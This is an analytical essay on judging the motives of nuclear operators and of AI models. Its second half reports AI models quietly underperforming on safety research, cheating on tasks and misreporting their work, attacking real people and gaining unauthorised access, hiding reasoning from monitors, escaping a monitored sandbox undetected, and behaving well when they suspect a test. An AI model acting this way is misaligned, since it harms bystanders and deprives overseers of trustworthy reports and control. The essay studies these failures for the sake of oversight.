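Different teams sometimes make the same mistake, but even when they don't, their versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of emergencies are so confusing that any model gets them wrong half the time, and that models handle the rest perfectly. Each model then fails in 1 emergency in 200. If failures were independent, two models would fail together in 1 emergency in 40,000, but here they do so in 1 in 400.

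A short test also cannot establish that two versions are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000. Testers who ran them for a year would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would think the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

Language models seem to have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different developers. *Great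 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text.

Both studies used models that are now old, and they measured wrong answers to test questions. Two models could share gaps in their knowledge and still respond differently to a bribe, because each developer trains its models' conduct in its own way. Until someone measures whether they do, a plant that installs two different models should expect some protection, but much less than the 1 in 10,000 that independent officers would give.

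A person and a machine probably have less in common than two language models do. Someone who wanted an alarm ignored would have to pay or threaten the operator and also find a way to influence the machine. That protection lasts only while the operator judges separately instead of approving whatever the machine recommends.

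## How well people's motives can be judged

An employer who fears that an operator will be offered a far larger bribe than any before cannot rely on the operator's clean record, and has to judge the operator's motives. Governments have done this for decades with people who work around nuclear weapons. They have the money, legal powers and incentive to do it well, so their methods are a fair test of whether anyone can judge a stranger's motives.

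### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy, which makes and maintains America's nuclear warheads, vets the people closest to them through its Human Reliability Program. The program's rules are published as *Human Reliability Program* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Staff need certification if they have access to the most dangerous quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, handle or guard nuclear explosives, or know the weak points in a shipment's protection.

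Managers can nominate other posts whose holders could do comparable damage. Before nominating one, they have to consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and introduce those controls if practicable. For example, if a manager changed a lock so that a technician could no longer open a vault alone, the department would need to know less about the technician.

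A candidate needs a "Q" clearance, which covers top-secret material, and then goes through four reviews that the department repeats at least every 12 months. The supervisor reports anything they know that bears on the employee's reliability. The rules list warning signs such as deceit, recurring money trouble, uncontrolled anger and the appearance of unusual stress. A physician examines the employee, and a psychologist interviews them every year and gives them a psychological test at the start and every third year. A management official considers these results together with those of drug and alcohol tests. A security specialist reviews the employee's security file.

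The drug and alcohol tests come without warning at least once a year, and an employee who fails to turn up within two hours counts as having refused. A breath-alcohol reading of 0.02 percent, a quarter of the drink-driving limit in most American states, bars the employee from these duties for 24 hours. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see a physician or psychologist before returning to normal duties. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

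Employees must also report any sign that they or a certified colleague may be unreliable. The department resolves "any doubt" about eligibility against the employee. An employee who appeals at a hearing has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that the circumstances are extraordinary, and the judge must also resolve doubts against the employee. This strictness gives people a reason to hide a drinking problem or a visit to a psychiatrist. It is softened a little by a rule that temporary removal is not in itself a reason to cut anyone's pay.

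The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have ended these rules on 13 July 2031 unless the department extended them. The department withdrew it on 9 July 2026 after objections, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal was still pending then. Neither version would change how the vetting works.

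The program does not cover operators at commercial power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has separate rules for those plants, which include background checks, a psychological assessment and random drug tests. The commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a lower rate of random testing for most plant employees.

The Human Reliability Program defines reliability as the ability to follow security and safety rules, and most of its reviews look for things that impair that ability. These reviews are a sensible way to find an operator who might silence the wrong panel on a night shift, but they can detect a disloyal employee only if the disloyalty comes with debts, drinking or visible strain. The department has to rely on interviews, the polygraph and colleagues to catch an employee who shows none of these signs but has decided to sell access to a vault.

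### Telling lies from truth

People are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

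Employers cannot easily solve this by hiring better interviewers. *Lie defectives*, in Science News, describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo found that individuals differed very little in their skill at detecting lies. The best scores were about 75 percent, no higher than luck alone would produce among so many people. Experienced judges of honesty did no better than inexperienced ones. Aamodt and Custer (2006) combined 108 studies in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* and reached the same conclusion about police officers, judges and psychologists. They also found no significant relationship between confidence and accuracy, so a vetting officer who feels sure about an applicant is no more likely to be right.

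Lies are hard to detect mainly because liars and truthful people behave so similarly that there is little to notice. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the behaviour that makes people suspect a lie with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying, and found that the two matched fairly well. This counts against the popular explanation that people look for the wrong signs, such as a failure to make eye contact. If the main difficulty is indeed the lack of noticeable differences, teaching interviewers about body language will not help much.

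The 54 percent figure also depends on how the experiments are designed. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data and examines the effects of researchers' near-universal practice of making half of the statements lies. Far fewer than half of job applicants are hiding something serious. Suppose one in 100 is, and interviewers judge as accurately as the participants in the experiments. Out of 10,000 applicants, they would suspect 47 of the 100 liars and 3,861 of the 9,900 honest people, so about one suspect in 83 would be lying. This is hardly better than picking applicants at random. In practice, interviewers who expect honesty would probably suspect fewer people and so miss more of the liars.

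A stronger objection is that most of these experiments are unlike a real investigation. Participants typically watched a stranger who had little to lose, and they could not ask questions or check the answers. In 2014 the communication researcher Timothy Levine and colleagues had experienced interrogators question students who might have cheated in a trivia game. The interrogators, who could ask what they liked and knew exactly what each student might have done, judged nearly all of them correctly. A vetting officer who asks where $40,000 came from, and then obtains the bank statements, has similar advantages.

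So vetting officers can probably do much better than 54 percent when there is a fact to find. But an operator who wrongly believes they would refuse every bribe would pass even a perfect lie detector.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying about something important produces a stronger reaction. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by the US National Research Council, is still the best-known scientific review of the method. It examined 52 sets of laboratory results and found a median accuracy index of 0.86. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, the unaided judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis scored roughly 0.61.

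The polygraph is therefore better than watching someone's face. To show why it still works badly for screening, the Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an index of 0.90. The examiner has to decide how suspicious a chart must look before an employee fails.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Others who fail | Spies who pass | Others who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
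| Set to catch 80 percent of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to fail very few honest employees | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first threshold, only about one in 200 employees who fail would be a spy. The department would have to investigate 1,598 innocent people, some of whom might lose their careers, and two spies would still pass. With the second, it would have to investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies would keep their jobs.

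The false alarms are so numerous because spies are so rare. Let b be the proportion of employees who are spies, s the proportion of spies who fail the test, and f the proportion of honest employees who fail it. Then

chance that someone who fails is a spy = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With the first threshold, b is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16. A spy is five times as likely to fail as an honest employee, but there are 999 honest employees for every spy. The test is much more useful when an investigator already has a suspect. If other evidence has put the chance of guilt at one in two, a failed test raises it to five in six.

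A pass is also some evidence that an employee is not a spy, though weaker evidence than people may assume. With the first threshold, a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,200. With the second, which fails hardly anyone, it lowers the chance only to one in 1,245, so the employer has little reason to feel reassured by a pass.

Real screening is probably less accurate than this example. Laboratory tests usually concern a specific act, whereas screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may know how to distort the chart. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. The council accepted that examinations may deter some people and prompt others to confess, but those benefits depend on what employees believe about the polygraph rather than on its accuracy.

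*Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) explains that Congress had directed the department to revamp its polygraph program in light of the review. A department guide to the Human Reliability Program says that the counterintelligence evaluation is no longer generally required and that each site now designates the posts that need it. Evaluating fewer people reduces the number of innocent people who fail, but it does not solve the problem that spies are rare, unless they are much more common in those posts.

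### Insiders who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two polygraph tests in that time. Bunn and Sagan use his case, among many others, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* to warn nuclear managers against assuming that vetting has solved the problem. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, avoided career moves that he knew would lead to a polygraph test. He also searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation.

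Knowing someone for years is not a reliable safeguard. One of the two bodyguards who assassinated the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 had served her for a long time and was her favourite. Bunn and Sagan connect this with the "halo effect", in which people assume that somebody they like is also trustworthy. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

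*A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, by Camp and Williams, compares ten espionage cases with seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites. They found that money was a motive in seven of the espionage cases and five of the insider cases, so vetting officers have good reason to look at people's finances. But a credit check would not reveal a motive like that of Smirnov, who, they report, wanted to buy a new stove and refrigerator.

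Colleagues see more of an employee than any vetting officer does, but they often keep quiet. Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley did maintenance work and carried supplies at five American nuclear plants, where he had unescorted access, though not to the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none reported his remarks. In 2010 he was arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

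Camp and Williams found no strong culture of reporting in any of their seven nuclear cases. In two, people at the site knew what was happening and said nothing, because of threats or because they thought the thefts were excusable. Investigators can also discount the reports they receive. In 1982, the ex-wife of Glenn Michael Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union, told investigators about his espionage, and they discounted her report. The following year they questioned his girlfriend, who thought the interview was more like "a five-minute job interview for a job at Kmart" than a check for a top-secret clearance.

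Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems. Before the attack, 97 percent had come to the attention of supervisors or co-workers for worrying behaviour, and their organisations had ignored the signs. But the study looked only at known saboteurs, so it does not show how many harmless employees behaved in the same way. Suppose that 10 percent of harmless employees do, because they are exhausted, angry with a manager or getting divorced. Among 10,000 employees, ten of them saboteurs, about 1,009 would show warning signs, and only about one in 100 of those would be a saboteur. Supervisors who ignore a warning sign will usually be right that the employee is harmless, which helps to explain why they keep doing it.

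*Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990) reports that guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded, non-nuclear sites. The study covered 62 reported crimes, 71 percent of them thefts or robberies, so the 41 percent probably represents about 18 incidents. The figure shows that hiring more guards adds insiders as well as protection, and that somebody has to vet the guards. It doesn't show that guards are less honest than other staff, since they may make up a large share of the workforce at such sites and have more opportunity to steal.

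Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong. A single spy who passed a polygraph shows that spies can pass, but the cases are poor evidence of how often such failures happen, because they leave out the dishonest applicants whom vetting turned away and the spies whom nobody has caught. Bunn and Sagan say that only a modest number of serious nuclear cases have come to light, and that secrecy has probably hidden others.

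### When the family is taken hostage

In December 2004, thieves dressed as police officers went to the homes of two managers of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland and took their families hostage. For security, the bank required two managers to open the vault together. The two men did so, and the thieves left with about £26 million.

Choosing managers of better character could not have prevented this. The bank's two-person rule protected it against one corrupt manager, but a gang that can seize two families can coerce both managers at once, however honest they are.

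Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes which concluded that coercion often succeeds, and note that Chechen terrorists commonly kidnapped people to force their relatives to act. Coates and Eisele (2014) add in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Reliability Implementation Guide* that the pressure can come from an insider's own family.

Prosecutors later charged one of the two managers with taking part willingly and alleged that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. He denied it and was acquitted in 2008. Prosecutors had nearly four years to gather evidence about a past act and still could not prove their account of his motive. A vetting officer has the harder task of predicting how someone would respond to a threat that nobody has yet made.

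Protection against coercion therefore has to come mostly from how the work is organised. A bank can fit a time lock, or require approval from a third person at another site whom the thieves would also have to find. Staff can learn a phrase that sounds like cooperation but alerts the police, though an employee will use it only if they believe the police can rescue their family.

The same problem arises when an operator's child goes missing on the morning of a shift. The plant would be safest if the operator told a supervisor at once and somebody else took over. Operators are more likely to tell a supervisor if they expect help than if they expect to lose their certification, so a rule that counts every doubt against the employee may discourage them from reporting.

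### What vetting can still do

Vetting can reasonably be defended as a deterrent, which works without reading anyone's mind. A dishonest person may not apply for a job that involves a yearly interview, a financial check and perhaps a polygraph test. Someone already in the job may refuse a bribe because a sudden improvement in their finances would attract attention. These effects depend on how likely a wrongdoer thinks detection is, so even an inaccurate test can deter people who believe in it. Deterrence is weaker against people like Hanssen, who know how the checks work.

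The clearest benefit of screening is that it removes people who are unfit to work. A breath test measures alcohol directly, and a doctor can find failing eyesight or a heart condition without guessing at anyone's motives. Many more employees drink too much than spy for a foreign power, so a positive result for alcohol is much less likely to be a false alarm than one for spying.

Moderately good vetting can also be useful if there are other safeguards. If vetting excluded half the corruptible applicants, the chance that two independent officers were both corruptible would fall by three-quarters. Bunn and Sagan want nuclear organisations to keep screening their staff, but to protect their material as though the screening had failed.

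Evidence that vetting reduces insider crime is much harder to find. Coates and Eisele tell organisations to measure the effectiveness of their programs, and their worked example is a fall in confirmed positive drug tests. They argue that staff who are not impaired by drugs are more reliable and "thus are more trustworthy". The claim about reliability is fair, as long as employees have not learned to evade the test. But Ames and Hanssen show that a disloyal employee can function well enough to keep a sensitive job for years. Neither Coates and Eisele nor Bunn and Sagan cite a study comparing insider crime at vetted and unvetted nuclear sites, and Bunn and Sagan describe empirical work on nuclear security as "in its infancy".

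The American nuclear industry has had few serious insider cases. This could be because vetting works or because very few employees ever want to sabotage a plant. No government would leave half of its weapons sites unvetted to find out, and the effect of vetting would be hard to detect even if one did. If unvetted staff committed one serious act per 10,000 years of work, and vetting halved that rate, researchers would need roughly half a million years of work in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

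For the residents, the case for a human operator is therefore weaker than it first seemed. An employer can learn a lot about an applicant's past, health and debts, which are all relevant to the risk. But it has no proven way to tell which of two healthy, solvent applicants with clean records would silence an alarm for $10 million or to save a child.

Employers could at least measure parts of the process. Bunn and Sagan suggest that managers ask how they could test whether staff report warning signs. A site could have a volunteer behave suspiciously for a month and count how many colleagues report it. The test would have to be a surprise. In 2004, inspectors found that the security contractor at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee had for years told guards about mock attacks up to three weeks in advance, including which buildings the attackers would target. The guards had earned ratings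 of "outstanding", and the contractor had collected $2.2 million in bonuses.

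## How well a machine's motives can be judged

Even if no employer can tell which of two healthy, solvent applicants would silence an alarm for $10 million, using a machine instead is an improvement only if an inspector can tell whether the machine would do the same. An inspector can gather evidence about a language model's motives in four ways: watching it in staged situations, questioning it and reading its written reasoning, searching the documents it learned from, and examining the numbers inside it while it works.

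### Staged situations

A staged situation should show how a model acts under pressure that rarely arises in ordinary use. It also lets the inspector change one detail at a time. If a model works carelessly only when its work would lead to changes in the model itself, self-protection explains the pattern better than a lack of skill does.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sabotage. The researchers gave GPT-5 and three Claude models the role of research assistant at an AI company, while another model played the staff and the computer system. Each task gave the assistant a chance to do poor work on purpose. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the research would change the assistant itself or another model, and whether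 the assistant worked alone.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that a person checked was a false alarm. Two of the Claude models often refused outright to help with research that they described as inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is inconvenient, but the supervisor knows about it. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model with a tendency to sabotage, because it might act only when it was highly confident of not being caught, or wait for some trigger. Tests could similarly miss an operator who would accept only a $10 million bribe.

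Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe other simulations in which models from 2026 covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. These cases prove that a model can behave this way, but they don't reliably show how often it would, because researchers look for scenarios in which something goes wrong.

OpenAI found a subtler kind of misconduct in November 2026. Its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

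A single run could not have revealed the gap. Astra failed most of the items under either description, so a supervisor would have blamed one bad result on a hard task. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the gap too. It grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. Astra's motive may therefore have been something like conscience. But an operator who disapproves of an instruction and quietly carries it out badly is still dangerous, because the people in charge believe the operator is doing the job.

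### Counting how often models cheat

Integrity is too broad to measure as a whole, but researchers can measure one part of it, whether a model follows the rules of a task when breaking them would be easier. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

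A plant choosing a machine could use these figures to rule some out. The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and two models from Google had very different rates, so the developer's name is a poor guide. Even the best model cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, or one in 125, whereas British engineers once held that no one should assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The comparison is rough, because Gray Swan's scenarios are more likely to prompt cheating than a normal shift would be. Cheating to finish a task is also a different fault from betraying a principal for a reward.

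Counts of cheating can be inaccurate. UK AISI used an automated monitor to find cheating by models in its cybersecurity tests, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. In one test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems.

A person reading the transcripts can miss cheating as well. A researcher writing as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, at first thought an automated grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its work looked honest. The researcher then looked more closely and found that the account gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which hid what the code did.

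### Answers and written reasoning

The easiest way to test a model's motives is to ask whether it would ignore an alarm for money. An inspector can't rely on the answer, because a model that would take the money and a model that would refuse it have probably both learned that "no" is the right answer.

A model can answer correctly and then act otherwise. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In a milder case from AISI's study of cheating, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried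 them out, so an interview would have recorded only the concerns.

Written reasoning may be much better evidence. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and this may reveal the aim of an action while there is still time to stop it. A supervisor could read that the machine had left an alarm unanswered because it thought the sensor was faulty, or because nobody was watching.

But the reasons in the notes may not be the real ones. Mythos 5 frequently wrote that its targets were part of the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications for this invalid. A supervisor who believed the notes would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and they advise evaluators to treat such an attack as important evidence of a failure, regardless of what the model wrote about a simulation.

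A model's written notes are most revealing when it cannot do the task without them, just as most people need paper for long division. Models are becoming less dependent on notes. AISI had models answer mathematics problems with no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Deciding to ignore an alarm takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so a model may be able to do it without writing anything down.

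AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving a specified topic out of their notes when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for ordinary use. OpenAI similarly concluded that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. It based this mainly on tests in which it had told the models to do so, and it had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In Astra's safety documentation, OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

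So far, watching a model's actions is a weak substitute for reading its notes. One AISI simulation tested whether models could escape a restricted computing environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not see their notes. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

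### Training data

A complete record of a model's training should show what its developer rewarded and whether anyone planted something. If the record contained thousands of examples in which a model put electricity output ahead of responding to an alarm, an inspector would have a good idea what to test for.

Training documents can affect a model in ways that nobody would guess from reading them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model also gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. An inspector reading the examples might have predicted only careless programming. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a class on security, the effect disappeared, though the code was the same. The model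 seems to have picked up a tendency from what the examples implied about the person writing them.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) is more troubling for anyone who checks models by reading their training data. The researchers gave one model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A person reading the numbers would have found no sign of owls in them, but a second model trained on them named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect depended on both models starting as the same model. Both experiments added a small, uniform set of examples to a finished model, so the effects may be weaker in a normal training run, where the examples vary much more. The experiments still show that clean-looking data is limited evidence of a clean model.

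### Inside the model

Each word a model reads or writes produces a pattern of activity, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers can feed these lists to a sparse autoencoder, a simpler network that breaks each list down into a few recurring features from a large catalogue. They name a feature by looking at the passages where it is active.

If an inspector could reliably find and suppress the features in a model that represent being watched, they could see whether it still answered alarms. That could settle whether the model answers them to protect the plant or to avoid correction, which its conduct alone does not show. This is a major advantage of examining a machine, because a vetting officer cannot remove an applicant's awareness of the interview.

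The labels on a model's features are guesses. A feature labelled "bribery" might be active when the model is about to accept a bribe, about to report one, or summarising a newspaper article about one. The catalogue of features also leaves out part of the model's activity, and the missing part could matter. To find out how far to trust these methods, researchers need to test them on a model whose motive somebody already knows.

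### Audits with a known answer

Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, carried out such a trial in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a program that scores its answers in place of a human. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this aim.

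Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. None knew what the aim was or how the researchers had instilled it. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would.

The three teams with full access identified the model's aim, and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, questions designed to get around the model's concealment, and searches of the training data. They used strange answers or active features to decide what to search for, and found the invented documents about scoring programs. In a follow-up, researchers who knew the answer compared eight techniques. In one, the model wrote the user's side of a conversation and revealed knowledge it had learned to conceal in its own replies.

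This is probably the best evidence that inspectors can discover a machine's motive when it has been trained to hide it. It supports the residents' demand for full access, though the fourth team lacked both the data and the internals, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The task was also easier than a real audit, because the teams knew there was something to find and the aim came from documents that described it in plain English. There would be no such documents for a tendency that arose by accident.

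*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. None admitted to its behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with various sets of tools. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the most effective tools needed only the model's replies and used other models to write a wide variety of questions. Some methods that had performed well by themselves did not help the agent. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples, and better training in concealment made all of them harder to catch. The model in the 2025 trial had learned its aim largely from documents, so audits of other models may well go worse.

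### A candidate who knows it is an interview

None of this helps much if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being audited. This evaluation awareness is now the main obstacle to judging a machine's motives. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether it would behave as its developer intended.

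A job candidate is in the same position. An honest candidate knows that an interview is a test and has no reason to pretend otherwise. But a dishonest candidate knows it too and gives the same answers, so the employer cannot tell the two apart. The 96 percent figure therefore does not count against Mythos 5.2's motives, but it greatly reduces how much its good behaviour in the test counts in their favour.

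Suppose a machine refuses every bribe when it suspects a test, but otherwise accepts one in 10,000. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of an inspector's trials, only the other 4 percent can reveal the problem. To be 95 percent confident of detecting it, the inspector would need about 750,000 trials, rather than the 30,000 that would be enough if the machine never suspected a test. If the machine recognised every staged bribe by some feature that they all shared, no number of trials would be enough.

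Earlier models were less suspicious, or at least mentioned it less. In Souly and colleagues' tests, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 17.1 percent of cases when it could write out its reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent. These tests differed from the one that produced the 96 percent figure, so the numbers don't form a trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic put the share at about 29 percent of transcripts for a later model, Mythos Preview. The share was higher when a scenario involved resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. Those situations most need testing, but they look like tests partly because they rarely happen outside them.

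A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. In a trap designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the test measured behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covered a single trap, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it raises the possibility that Fable 5.2's good score of 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's tracker comes partly from the model recognising the scenarios.

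Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that recognising a test affected its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from the model's behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one. In 43 percent of them, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a particular choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse. The objection is fair, because noticing a test is not a problem if the model behaves as it would have anyway. Anthropic had tried to measure this in 2025 by suppressing the features linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then misbehaved somewhat more often.

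Experts can therefore disagree about how to interpret the same models' behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of the test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made the tests much less informative. Apollo Research (2026) has also argued that this awareness will become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models should be better at hiding it.

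One reply, from Souly and colleagues, is that if a task itself makes a model suspect a test, it should do the same in real use, so the test still predicts how the model will behave. They therefore concentrated on making the surroundings realistic, by copying the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. When models had to say which of two transcripts of ordinary work came from a test, the best was right only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise as tests.

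But a machine that suspects it is being tested may also mistake a real emergency for a drill. Mythos 5's attack on real people is one example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them access. In a control room, a model that mistook falling coolant flow for an exercise might try something it would never risk if it knew the reactor was real.

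### Whether trained integrity carries over

An honest job candidate behaves the same way after being hired as before. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training could reliably produce this consistency, it would hardly matter whether a model could recognize a test. It therefore matters a great deal whether good conduct learned in one setting carries over to others.

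In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a temptation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the models' scores on that test but not on separate audits.

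Given the last result, a developer could train a control-room model on simulated alarms until it answered every one, and still learn little about how it would act when a manager phoned with an unusual request. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, makes the same point about alignment tests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Companies publish their models' scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

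Jack Lindsey was less optimistic, writing in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over much better than others, but it means an inspector cannot assume that a particular model was trained with one of the better methods.

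GPT-6 Astra did well on one test and badly on another. After the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without the safeguards it has in normal use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, while Sol did not. An inspector who used either test alone to predict how the two models would rank on the other would have got the order wrong.

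### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

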